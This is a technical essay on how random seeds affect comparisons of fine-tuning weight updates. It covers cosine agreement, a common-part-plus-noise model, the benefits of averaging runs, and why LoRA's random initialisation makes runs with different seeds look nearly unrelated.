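# Agreement between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed, and what it can show about a training method

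## Seeds, recipes and the claim that a model moved toward a method

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers of language models have many fine-tuning procedures. To learn how these procedures differ, researchers often subtract the old weights from the new ones and compare the results. But fine-tuning uses random numbers, so running the same procedure twice with different random numbers produces two different models. Some of the difference between any two fine-tuned models therefore comes from the random numbers rather than the procedure.

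Suppose a team has a new training method, X, and wants to know which of two familiar methods, A or B, it resembles. The team trains one model with each method, starting all three from the same weights, and compares the changes in weights by their cosine, a number that runs from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). X's change has a cosine of 0.34 with A's and 0.17 with B's, so someone concludes that X works like A.

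Before believing this, the team would need to know the cosine between two trainings with A that differ only in their seed. If it is 0.35, X came about as close to A as a repeat of A would, but if it is 0.95, X ended up far from both A and B. One training per method isn't enough to show how much 0.34 and 0.17 would change if the team trained all three models again, and a factor of two can arise merely because trainings with B scatter more than trainings with A. The team would also need to check that all three trainings used the same examples for the same number of steps, since otherwise the cosines may reflect the data. Even if all these checks came out well, the team would know only where the weights went and would need a separate argument for any claim about how X works.

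### Base model, method, recipe, run

The *base model* is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, where all the training being compared starts. A *method* is a training objective and procedure. A *recipe* is a method together with its data, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and its number of steps. A *run* is one execution of a recipe and yields one checkpoint. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices. The team asked about three methods but compared one run of each of three recipes, with a single seed per recipe.

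Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of three methods that recur in the research, gives the model prompts with target answers and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's t-th token.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is designed to raise the likelihood of the preferred answer and lower that of the other, relative to a fixed reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The model generates no answers during training.

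*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples a group of answers to each question and a reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 therefore get advantages of +1, +1, -1 and -1, and training makes the first two more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the default algorithm in most open-source frameworks for this kind of training.

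LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts which weights can change, and a developer can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes the base weights and adds a product BA to a d × k weight matrix, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model.

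*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, DPO and GRPO with one gradient formula. The formula takes the weight change that would make each token in a set of answers more likely, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages the results. In SFT, the answers come from a curated dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In DPO, they come from a model that has finished supervised training, and in GRPO, they come from the current version of the model being trained. Two methods that use similar answers and similar coefficients should therefore move the weights in similar directions.

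Published comparisons fit that expectation. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares LoRA runs with different losses on Qwen3-4B, all at seed 42. SFT has a cosine of 0.977 with a variant that discards the incorrect answers, about 0.74 with a GRPO that learns from stored answers, about 0.06 with DPO, and close to 0 with a GRPO that learns from freshly sampled answers. In *GRRR* (2026), which computes its cosines on matrices derived from the updates, an SFT run and a GRPO run with matched data and compute reach 0.98, while the other pairs from a shared base lie between 0.003 and 0.146. *GRRR* infers that data and training scale matter more than the label SFT or RL. One matched pair is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Still, cosines between SFT and GRPO runs range from almost 0 to almost 1 across these two papers, so a cosine is primarily a comparison of two specific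 recipes.

### What a seed sets, and what it leaves open

In a LoRA run, the seed sets the random starting values of the matrix A and the order of the training examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names initialisation and batch order as the two main ways a seed affects a fine-tuned model. If the recipe uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, the seed also determines which part.

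In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just generated, so the seed also affects which answers are sampled. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Two GRPO runs with different seeds therefore train on partly different text, even with the same recipe and questions. In SFT and DPO, the seed can only change the order of a fixed set of examples.

Whether a seed setting controls all of these choices depends on the code, so a result over three seeds is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they varied. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds and discloses that the setting controlled initialisation and dropout but not data shuffling, so all three runs saw the same batches in the same order. The paper describes its spread across seeds as a lower bound.

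A seed does not fix the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can change the sum because computers round after each addition. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and a few operations add up the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. A language model's forward pass, which computes its output, normally contains no such operation. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, and the widely used FlashAttention code has such an operation in its backward pass. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation of a common training library, lists the backward pass of all three of its fast attention implementations as non-deterministic by default. A developer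 can force deterministic behaviour, which is often slower, but PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases or across platforms.

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that a rerun with the same seeds reproduces the data split exactly but may not reproduce every trained weight. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes a simpler source of variation. Under a time limit, a busy machine completes fewer passes through the data, so the run stops at a different point in training.

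Rounding differences can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit of the initial parameters led to vastly different final models. According to *GRAIN* (2026), they studied computer-vision networks trained from scratch, so their result doesn't show how far a short fine-tuning run would drift. A team can measure that drift by running its recipe twice with the same seed. Runs with different seeds are subject to the same hardware noise, in addition to everything the seed changes.

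### Measuring the change

A model with three weights is enough to illustrate the measures. Its base weights are (1.0, 2.0, -1.0), and one fine-tuning run ends at (1.2, 1.9, -0.8). The *weight update*, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, here (0.2, -0.1, 0.2). Its *norm* is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3. For a matrix, the same calculation over all entries gives the Frobenius norm.

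A second run, at another seed, ends at (1.2, 2.2, -1.1). Its update is (0.2, 0.2, -0.1), and the norm is again 0.3. The *cosine* of two updates u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the entries pairwise and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the norm of u. For these two runs the numerator is 0.04 - 0.02 - 0.02 = 0, so the cosine is 0: the runs changed the weights by the same amount in unrelated directions. An update of (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) would have cosine 0.04 / 0.09 ≈ 0.44 with the first run's. An update of (0.4, -0.2, 0.4) would have cosine 1 with it and twice its norm. *Directional agreement* is the cosine between two updates, and it carries no information about their size.

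Researchers can apply the same measures to a network's activations, the internal numbers it produces on its way from input to output. An *activation shift* is the change in these numbers, on fixed inputs, after fine-tuning. Suppose the three weights belong to one unit that multiplies three input values by its weights and adds the products. On the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), the base model's unit gives 1, 1 and 2. After the first run it gives 1.2, 1.1 and 2.2, a shift of (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) with norm 0.3. After the second run it gives the same three values, so the two activation shifts have cosine 1, although the two weight updates have cosine 0.

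Any reported agreement between activation shifts depends on the inputs used to measure it. On the input (0, 1, 0), the first run lowers the unit's value by 0.1 and the second raises it by 0.2.

Real updates have far more than three entries, so a much smaller cosine can count as large. Two random directions in a space of four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00002. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random perturbations of the weights. On two models of three to four billion parameters, it finds cosines of about 0.0001 between the two methods' updates. If the team's X, A and B changed billions of weights, 0.34 and 0.17 are both far above chance, but they may reflect something the three runs shared other than a way of learning.

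### Same score, same size, same direction

People who ask whether a result survives a change of seed may be asking whether the runs reach the same score, change the model by the same amount, or change it in the same direction. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, as the three-weight example shows for size and direction.

The question about scores has the longest history. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four language-understanding tasks, varying only the seeds. One seed set the starting values of the small final layer, another set the data order, and they ran every combination. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across runs. With either seed held fixed, it was still 6.6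 or 6.7 points, so the two sources contributed about equally. Some runs did little better than always guessing the most common label. The best run scored 77.3, about seven points above the published results for the same model, a larger gain than many papers claim for a new method.

*GRAIN* followed later advice to use small learning rates and train for longer, and still observed high variance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran one LoRA recipe for reasoning in Greek at three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The model still reasoned in Greek in all three runs, so a behaviour can be stable across seeds even when the score varies.

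In safety measurements too, the direction of a change can be consistent while its size varies with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Random sampling of the model's answers accounts for part of that gap.

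The claim that X works like A rests on size and above all on direction, so none of these score experiments bears on it directly. Size and direction can behave quite differently from scores. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which fine-tunes models to predict brain activity, LoRA updates from two seeds have a cosine of only 0.026, yet the resulting models compute nearly the same function.

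## Direction and size of a weight update across seeds

To see how real runs can come to resemble the two in the three-weight example, equal in size but unrelated in direction, split each run's weight update into a part that all runs of the recipe share and a part that belongs to one run alone:

uᵢ = μ + εᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the update of run i. The *common part*, μ, is the average update over all the seeds the recipe could have used. The *seed noise*, εᵢ, is run i's update minus that average, so it averages to zero over many seeds. The noise's covariance matrix, Σ, describes how much each weight varies from seed to seed and which weights vary together. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of its diagonal entries and equals the average squared length of the noise.

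Every recipe has an average update, so the split holds by definition. What counts as common depends on what varies between runs. If all runs see the training examples in the same order, as they did in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, the effect of that order is part of μ. If a team picks its seeds independently, the noise in one run is independent of the noise in another. *MaP* (2025) uses the same split for checkpoints saved during pretraining and averages recent ones to reduce the noise. Those checkpoints come from a single run, each continuing from the last, so the independence of their noise is an assumption that could fail.

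"Noise" means only that this part of the update does not repeat. It may still do useful work in the run that has it.

### The expected cosine and the expected norm

Multiplying out the product of two runs' updates gives

uᵢ · uⱼ = ‖μ‖² + μ · εᵢ + μ · εⱼ + εᵢ · εⱼ.

The last three terms average to zero, because the noise does and because the two runs' noises are independent. The average product is therefore ‖μ‖². When we multiply an update by itself, the last term becomes ‖εᵢ‖², which averages tr Σ, so the average squared norm is ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. Dividing one by the other gives the expected within-method cosine, and a square root gives the expected norm:

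r = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ), norm = √(‖μ‖² + tr Σ).

Both are approximations, and they are very accurate when norms barely vary between runs. The quantity r, the *reliability* of a single update, is the share of its squared length that all runs have in common.

Suppose every run has an update of norm 10. If two runs have a cosine of 0.36, then ‖μ‖² is 36 and tr Σ is 64, so the common part has length 6 and the noise has length 8. If the cosine is 0.07, the common part has length 2.6 and the noise 9.6. The norm is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports both of these cosines between two seeds of the same loss, at the lowest and highest learning rates tested.

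The distance between two runs is √(2 tr Σ), or the norm times √(2(1 - r)). Whenever r is below 0.5, two runs of one recipe are farther from each other than either is from the base model. The LoRA runs in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* are an extreme case. Their cosine of 0.026 implies a distance of √(2 × 0.974) ≈ 1.396 times the norm, and the paper reports the same value. This match is not extra evidence for the model, because the cosine determines the distance when updates have equal norm. Although 97% of their squared length was in the part that does not repeat, the updates were not small. The largest singular value of an update, which is the most it can stretch any input, was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen weight matrix.

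### Why norms repeat when directions do not

The squared norm of the noise is a sum over a very large number of weights, so in any one run the entries that are larger than usual are mostly offset by others that are smaller. With d independent entries of similar size, the norm varies between runs by a fraction of the order of 1/√d. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested this scaling on the internal activations of seven language models and found that the relative variation of the norm fell as d to the power -0.50 ± 0.18. It measured activations across prompts, not updates across seeds, but the same reasoning applies. The direction of the noise still differs from run to run. Noise alone should therefore produce nearly the same norm in every run, so a closely repeated norm does not show that the runs learned the same thing.

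In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and repeated most runs once with a new seed and a new sample of the data. On Qwen, the weight updates had norms of 10.4 and 10.5 for the two SFT runs, 12.1 and 12.0 for two runs on Wikipedia text, and 1.37 for each of two DPO runs. The SmolLM2 norms also matched to within about 1%.

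Altaf also trained a DPO control in which a random half of the preference pairs had their labels swapped, which left nothing to learn. Its update had a norm of 1.37 too. On held-out pairs, the two real DPO runs picked the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. Training on Wikipedia text with the words in scrambled order gave a norm of 12.3, close to the 12.1 for the intact text. The norm did change with the length of training. On Python code, a 680-step run had a norm of 6.3 and a 1,820-step run had a norm of 10.1, close to the SFT runs of similar length.

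2.7 times as many steps produced an update 1.6 times as long. The update would have been 2.7 times as long if every step had pointed the same way, and √2.7 ≈ 1.6 times as long if the steps had been unrelated, as in a random walk. The updates in the SmolLM2 runs grew at about the same rate. This is consistent with much of an update's length coming from steps that partly cancel. But the growth rate doesn't measure the noise, because a path that curved the same way in every run would also make the update grow more slowly than a straight path would.

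Low numerical precision can spoil measurements of both direction and size. In a first round of experiments, Altaf stored the weights in a 16-bit format, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed because rounding erased the small updates. The changes that remained were largely an artefact of the rounding.

### Fifty runs of one recipe

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) studied this geometry with far more runs. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a different seed each time. The seed set the order of the images and how the training code randomly altered them. In each layer, all the updates had nearly the same norm, and the angle between any two of them was nearly the same. They averaged the weights from all 50 runs to estimate the centre, which is the base weights plus μ. Individual runs lay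 an average of 13.133 from this estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

The noise model predicts how much closer an average of several runs should lie. Averaging N independent runs divides the squared length of the noise by N. A small correction is necessary, because the estimated centre contains some noise of its own and includes the runs in question. The squared distance of an N-run average from the 50-run average should then be tr Σ × (1/N - 1/50), and for one run it is tr Σ × (1 - 1/50). The predicted distance is

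13.133 × √(1/N - 1/50) / √(1 - 1/50).

| Runs in the average | Distance that Jang and colleagues measured | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.192 ± 0.003 | 9.191 |
| 3 | 7.439 ± 0.025 | 7.426 |
| 5 | 5.633 ± 0.014 | 5.628 |

The fit is excellent, but it is weak evidence about how the runs are arranged. For any 50 points, the squared distance from their centre to the average of a subset of N, averaged over every possible subset, follows this formula exactly. The narrow scatter in the table is more informative. If the runs had formed two clusters, the average of two runs from the same cluster would have been farther from the centre than the average of one run from each. The distances for pairs differed by only about 0.003, so these runs look like a single cloud around one centre.

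Jang and colleagues propose that the noise is Gaussian within each layer. In support, they added random noise to the 50-run average, matching its size in each layer to the spread of the real runs. The resulting models classified ImageNet about as accurately as real fine-tuned ones. A single run scored 79.72% and the 50-run average 80.59%, so in this recipe the unshared part of an update seems to have lowered accuracy slightly, about as much as random noise of the same size did.

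Biases and the final classifier agreed more closely between runs (smaller angles, so higher cosines) than the attention and MLP layers, which hold most of the weights. The angles also shrank as training went on, so a cosine from an early checkpoint can understate the agreement at the end. Angles for individual rows of a weight matrix varied much more between pairs of runs, as expected with fewer entries to average over. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, optimisers and datasets, usually over five runs each, but all the models tested were image models.

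### Weak agreement and unstable agreement

A low cosine between two runs' weight updates can mean that the updates have little in common, or that cosines vary widely from pair to pair. We need to know how much cosines vary by chance to distinguish these explanations.

Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected cosine of 0 and a typical cosine of about 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the derivation. A random vector of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly over d coordinates, so its component along any chosen direction has a typical size of 1/√d. In the paper's 384 dimensions that is about 0.05, so a cosine of 0.07 would be unremarkable. In a million dimensions it is 0.001, and 0.07 is seventy times the typical chance value. Two updates with that cosine certainly share something, but 93% of their squared length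 is unshared, so a statistically significant cosine can show that μ exists even when μ makes up little of the update.

The figure 1/√d assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. Real noise may be stronger in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be its variances along its principal directions. The product of two independent noise vectors then has a standard deviation of √(λ₁² + λ₂² + ...), which is √tr(Σ²). Dividing by the noise's average squared length, tr Σ, gives a typical cosine of 1/√d_eff, where

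d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

is the *effective dimension*. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when all the noise lies along a single line.

Concentrating even a modest share of the noise in one direction sharply reduces d_eff. Suppose a million directions carry noise, and one of them accounts for 10% of its squared length. Then d_eff is about 1/0.1² = 100, and the noise of two runs typically has a cosine of about 0.1 or -0.1. For a recipe with r = 0.07, one pair of seeds might give 0.16 and the next -0.02. If the million directions were equally noisy, agreement would be just as weak but stable, with every pair giving almost exactly 0.07. Noise along μ itself makes agreement vary more, because it lengthens the common part in some runs and shortens it in others.

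The scatter of distances from the centre in *Model Stock* gives a rough estimate of the effective dimension, d_eff. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of this distance should be a fraction 1/√(2 d_eff) of its mean. A standard deviation of 0.004 on a mean of 13.133 implies a d_eff of around five million. The averages of three runs scattered more than this implies, and alone they would suggest about 45,000. Even the lower figure puts the typical chance cosine near 0.005, so agreement in that recipe was very stable.

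In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), agreement between seeds was weak but fairly steady. Across 18 pairs of seeds, low-rank updates to models that relate images to text had cosines between 0.14 and 0.24. The pairs cover two tasks, so some of that range may come from the tasks rather than the seeds.

Measuring d_eff directly takes many runs, because the main noise directions found in a small sample are partly due to chance. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) therefore finds the main noise directions in eight runs and evaluates them on another eight. These runs use a small network because pretraining a language model 16 times would cost too much. The paper describes the noise as dispersed and, to simplify the mathematics, then treats it as equally strong in all directions.

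The *participation ratio* that Altaf reports has the same form as d_eff, but it measures how a single update spreads over the directions of one weight matrix, so it gives very little information about how the next run would differ. The Qwen SFT update scored 0.38 of the maximum, against 0.75 for a random matrix.

### What averaging buys

Averaging the updates of N runs leaves μ as it is and reduces the average squared length of the noise to tr Σ / N. The share of the average's squared length that is common is then ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ / N). Dividing top and bottom by ‖μ‖² + tr Σ turns this into r / (r + (1 - r)/N), or

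reliability of an N-run average = Nr / (1 + (N - 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how much longer a test must be to give reliable scores. Here it also gives the expected cosine between two separate averages, each taken over N runs of the same recipe.

With r = 0.07, averaging two runs raises the reliability only to 0.13, and averaging ten raises it to 0.43. Reaching 0.8 takes 54 runs. With r = 0.36, two runs give 0.53 and eight are enough for 0.8. A team that wants to know where a recipe moves the weights may therefore need a handful of runs or several dozen, and the norm of the update doesn't show which. At a reliability of 0.8, the average has a cosine of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with μ.

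The same formula explains the merging method that gives *Model Stock* its name. An average of a few updates is too long because it still contains some noise. Multiplying it by a factor t below 1 moves the merged model back toward the base model. The scaled average is closest to μ when t = (μ · ū) / ‖ū‖², where ū is the average update. The numerator has expected value ‖μ‖² and the denominator ‖μ‖² + tr Σ / N, so t is the reliability of the average. Jang and colleagues derived it geometrically. For two runs at an angle θ, they give the mixing weight as 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ), which is the formula above with N = 2 and r = cos θ.

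They applied it layer by layer. With two finished runs, this moved the merged model closer to the centre, from a distance of 9.19 to 7.62. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, while average accuracy on five sets of unusual or altered images rose from 47.8% to 50.4%. The distances also show how much the runs shared. Under the noise model, applying the factor t should multiply the squared distance by t, so t was about 0.69 and r about 0.52. With three runs the distance fell from 7.44 to 6.49, which gives an r of 0.51. Roughly half of each update's squared length was therefore common to all the runs. This is an average over the whole network, since the cosine varies between layers.

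### Tests on language models

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested much of this on Laya, a language model with 421 million parameters that picks an answer to a multiple-choice question in one pass rather than writing text. They fine-tuned all its weights with one recipe at four seeds, and added variants that changed the data or one training setting. The weight updates from runs of one recipe had an average cosine of 0.42, a little below the value implied for CLIP. Two of these runs were 1.07 times as far apart as the main run was from the base model, close to the √(2 × 0.58) ≈ 1.08 that the noise model gives.

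Weight updates from runs of different recipes had an average cosine of 0.41. Most recipes shared 79% to 86% of their training examples with the main one, so the part their updates had in common was mostly what any training on those examples would produce. A recipe's μ can therefore be large without being specific to that recipe.

Khan and colleagues also subtracted the main run from two other runs of the same recipe and found that the two differences had a cosine of 0.50. The noise model predicts exactly this value, because the common parts cancel and each difference contains the main run's noise with a minus sign. The inner product of the two differences therefore averages tr Σ, while each has an average squared length of 2 tr Σ. Two models measured against the same third run will have a cosine near 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common. The variants, measured in this way, had an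 average cosine of 0.45 with one another.

To avoid this problem, they subtracted from each variant a plain run with the same seed number, so that no two differences shared a reference. Across seeds, the differences had a cosine of 0.04 for a variant trained on extra examples with rewritten option names, and 0.02 for a variant that left out the shuffling of options. They concluded that about 3% of the squared length of such a difference comes from the recipe. That may be an overestimate, because a control that paired one difference from each variant also gave a cosine of 0.02, and only the first variant exceeded it.

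Yet adding the first variant's weight difference to two plain runs that had never seen the rewritten names gave them 86% and 72% of the variant's improvement on questions with such names. Their general accuracy fell by 1.6 points (within the margin of error) and 3.9 points. A direction that accounts for a few hundredths of a difference's squared length can evidently hold most of what the extra training taught, so a low cosine between seeds does not mean the part the differences share is unimportant.

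It is less clear whether averaging runs also improves a language model's scores. An average of Laya's four plain runs scored 0.3 points above its members, with an interval from -0.6 to 1.3. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SeedLoRA*, report significant gains in mathematics, code and instruction following from merging LoRA runs trained on the same task with different seeds. They attribute the gains to complementary strengths in the separate runs. The noise model allows a simpler explanation, in which merging cancels noise that slightly lowered the scores, as it seems to have done in CLIP. Both explanations predict higher scores, so the gains can't be used to choose between them. Replacing each run's noise with random noise of the same size, as Jang and colleagues did, would help distinguish them, because random noise contains no complementary strengths.

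## Why two LoRA runs of one recipe look almost unrelated

Four runs that changed all of Laya's weights had an average cosine of 0.42 across seeds, whereas two LoRA runs in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* had a cosine of 0.026. The models and tasks differ, but the random starting values of A in LoRA's ΔW = BA also add seed noise that full fine-tuning lacks. If A hardly changes during training, it restricts the update to a small, random set of directions.

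### One training step

Take a weight matrix with n inputs, and let G be the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. G is the direction in which ordinary gradient descent would change the matrix. Under LoRA, a step changes B in proportion to GAᵀ and A in proportion to BᵀG. Because B is zero at the start, A doesn't move on the first step, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out. With learning rate η, the first step gives

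B = ηGAᵀ, and so ΔW = BA = ηGAᵀA.

LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, which doesn't change its direction. Each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the r rows of A, where r is the adapter's rank (not the reliability), so ΔW can respond to only r of the n independent directions in which an input can vary. According to *LoRA-GA²* (2026), much the same holds for a whole run if the steps are small: LoRA passes the entire sequence of gradients through the AᵀA of the starting values.

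Suppose the matrix has four inputs and two outputs, and the adapter has rank 1. G adds (1, 2) to the output when the first input is 1, and ignores the other inputs. One seed gives A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and another gives A = (1, -1, 1, -1). With η = 1, the two updates are

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First output | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, -1, 1, -1) |
| Second output | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, -2, 2, -2) |

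The two updates have a cosine of 0, yet on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) both add (1, 2) to the output, as G would. They differ only in how they respond to the second and fourth inputs, which have nothing to do with the task.

If every entry of A is 1 or -1 at random, the first column of the update is the same for every seed, and the other three columns have random signs. The random columns add nothing to the cosine between two seeds on average, so the expected cosine is 1/4, the rank divided by the number of inputs.

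The same ratio holds for larger matrices. Suppose the rows of A are random, perpendicular and of length 1. Then GAᵀA is a projection of G onto r random directions out of n, which keeps an average of r/n of G's squared length. Averaged over all possible A, the update is (r/n)G, with squared length (r/n)²‖G‖². Dividing the squared length of the average by the average squared length gives

expected cosine between seeds = r/n.

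This is also the reliability of the update when A is the only source of noise. If A has independent Gaussian entries, the ratio is r/(n + r + 1), which is almost the same when r is small. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) similarly describes LoRA training as ordinary fine-tuning in which the random A adds noise to every gradient.

For Qwen3-4B, which has a width of 2,560, the expected cosine at LoRA rank 32 is 32 / 2,560 = 0.0125, so almost 99% of an update's squared length would be specific to its seed. Doubling the rank would double the expected cosine, so within-method agreement depends partly on a setting unrelated to the training objective.

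### Output directions and input directions

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank one. It can be written G = gxᵀ, where x holds the activations entering the matrix and g is the change in its output that would reduce the loss fastest. The first LoRA step is then

ΔW = η g (AᵀAx)ᵀ.

The output direction g doesn't depend on A, so it is identical for every seed. Seeds differ only in the input direction, AᵀAx, which has an expected cosine of about r/n between two seeds. The cosine of two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their output and input directions, here about 1 × r/n in expectation.

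When the input x appears again, the update adds ηg‖Ax‖² to the output. The number ‖Ax‖² is a sum of r random squares and varies between seeds by about √(2/r) of its value, or 25% at rank 32, so both runs push the output in the same direction by similar amounts. The rest of the update acts on inputs perpendicular to x and has little effect if such inputs are rare. Activations can therefore agree across seeds much better than weights do.

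### Two seeds and three learning rates

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rank-32 adapters on its attention matrices, using two seeds and three learning rates. The cosine between two runs with the same loss but different seeds was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, 5×10⁻⁷, and 0.36 at the highest, 5×10⁻⁵.

The singular vectors of each update pair its main output directions with its main input directions, so the two sides can be compared separately. Across seeds, the top output directions had a cosine of 0.99 and the top input directions 0.07. The product of these cosines is 0.07, which matches the cosine of the full updates at the lowest learning rate. The output sides also agreed beyond the top direction, with a median angle of 26° between the spaces spanned by the top eight output directions, compared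 with 76° for unrelated runs.

Still, 0.07 is more than five times the 0.0125 that a fixed A would give. A moves after the first step. B grows in proportion to η and A's gradient is proportional to B, so A changes in proportion to η² and its effect on BA is of order η³. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves that treating A as fixed is accurate to that order. At a small learning rate, the error is tiny over a few steps, but it can add up over the many steps of a run.

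A rough calculation shows that the movement of A during training can matter. The PEFT library draws A's entries from a uniform distribution, and with 2,560 inputs their typical size is 0.011. The Adam optimiser changes a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so in 1,000 steps at 5×10⁻⁷ an entry can move by about 0.0005, or 4% of its typical size. But the rows of A all move in directions that strengthen the response to x, so their movements add up, while their random starting values partly cancel. Thirty-two movements of 4% add up to about 1.4 row lengths, compared with √32 ≈ 5.7 for the random part. The square of that ratio is 0.06, enough to explain most of the gap between 0.0125 and 0.07. At 5×10⁻⁵, an entry could move by more than four times its typical starting size, so much higher agreement is unsurprising.

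*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) similarly divides the activations inside an adapter into noise from the random start and signal from the accumulated steps. Higher learning rates and longer training both let the signal grow larger.

Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, report much stronger agreement. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight image-classification tasks on seven versions of CLIP, with three seeds each. The cosine between seeds averaged 0.424. If A had stayed at its starting values, the average would be 16 / 768 ≈ 0.02, and random vectors of the same size would typically have a cosine of 0.0002. The runs made up to 76 passes through the data, so A may have moved far from its starting values.

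Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, give a reason to expect some agreement even though A is random. If all runs start with the same gradient and go downhill, every update has a positive component along the same downhill direction. The average of the updates, each scaled to length 1, therefore can't be zero, so the expected cosine between two runs, which equals the squared length of that average, is positive. Their proof assumes a fixed gradient and infinitely small steps, and it doesn't determine how large the cosine will be or rule out negative values for individual pairs. In the same experiments, adapters for different tasks on the same base model had an average cosine of 0.014, so the agreement of 0.424 came mostly from the task.

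### Mixing the two seeds

Nikolich and colleagues also mixed the updates from their two seeds in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises and then falls between two models, researchers call the rise a *barrier* and usually take it as a sign that the models found different solutions. At the midpoint, the loss was only 0.004 higher.

The four-input example suggests why. Mixing its two updates keeps the part they share and cancels some of the noise. Their average has rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0), so it still adds (1, 2) to the output when the first input is 1 but no longer responds to the second and fourth inputs.

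The lack of a barrier is weaker evidence than a high cosine would be, because runs with quite different updates can also have no barrier between them. SFT and the GRPO that learns from stored answers had none, despite their cosine of about 0.74. The losses also measured only how much probability the model gave to the correct final answer when that answer came directly after the question, without any reasoning.

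### Comparing A and B separately

It may seem natural to compare the two runs' A matrices and B matrices rather than their products. But many pairs of matrices give the same update. If C is any invertible r × r matrix, then

BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A).

For example, we can reorder the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way without changing BA. The old and new A would have a cosine near 0, although the two models are identical.

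Random starts also make the B matrices look unrelated. In the rank-one case, B after the first step is ηg(Ax)ᵀ. Its output direction is g for every seed, but Ax is a random vector with 32 entries, so the cosine between two seeds' B matrices averages 0 and is typically within about 0.18 of it. Comparing B entry by entry would miss that the output directions are the same.

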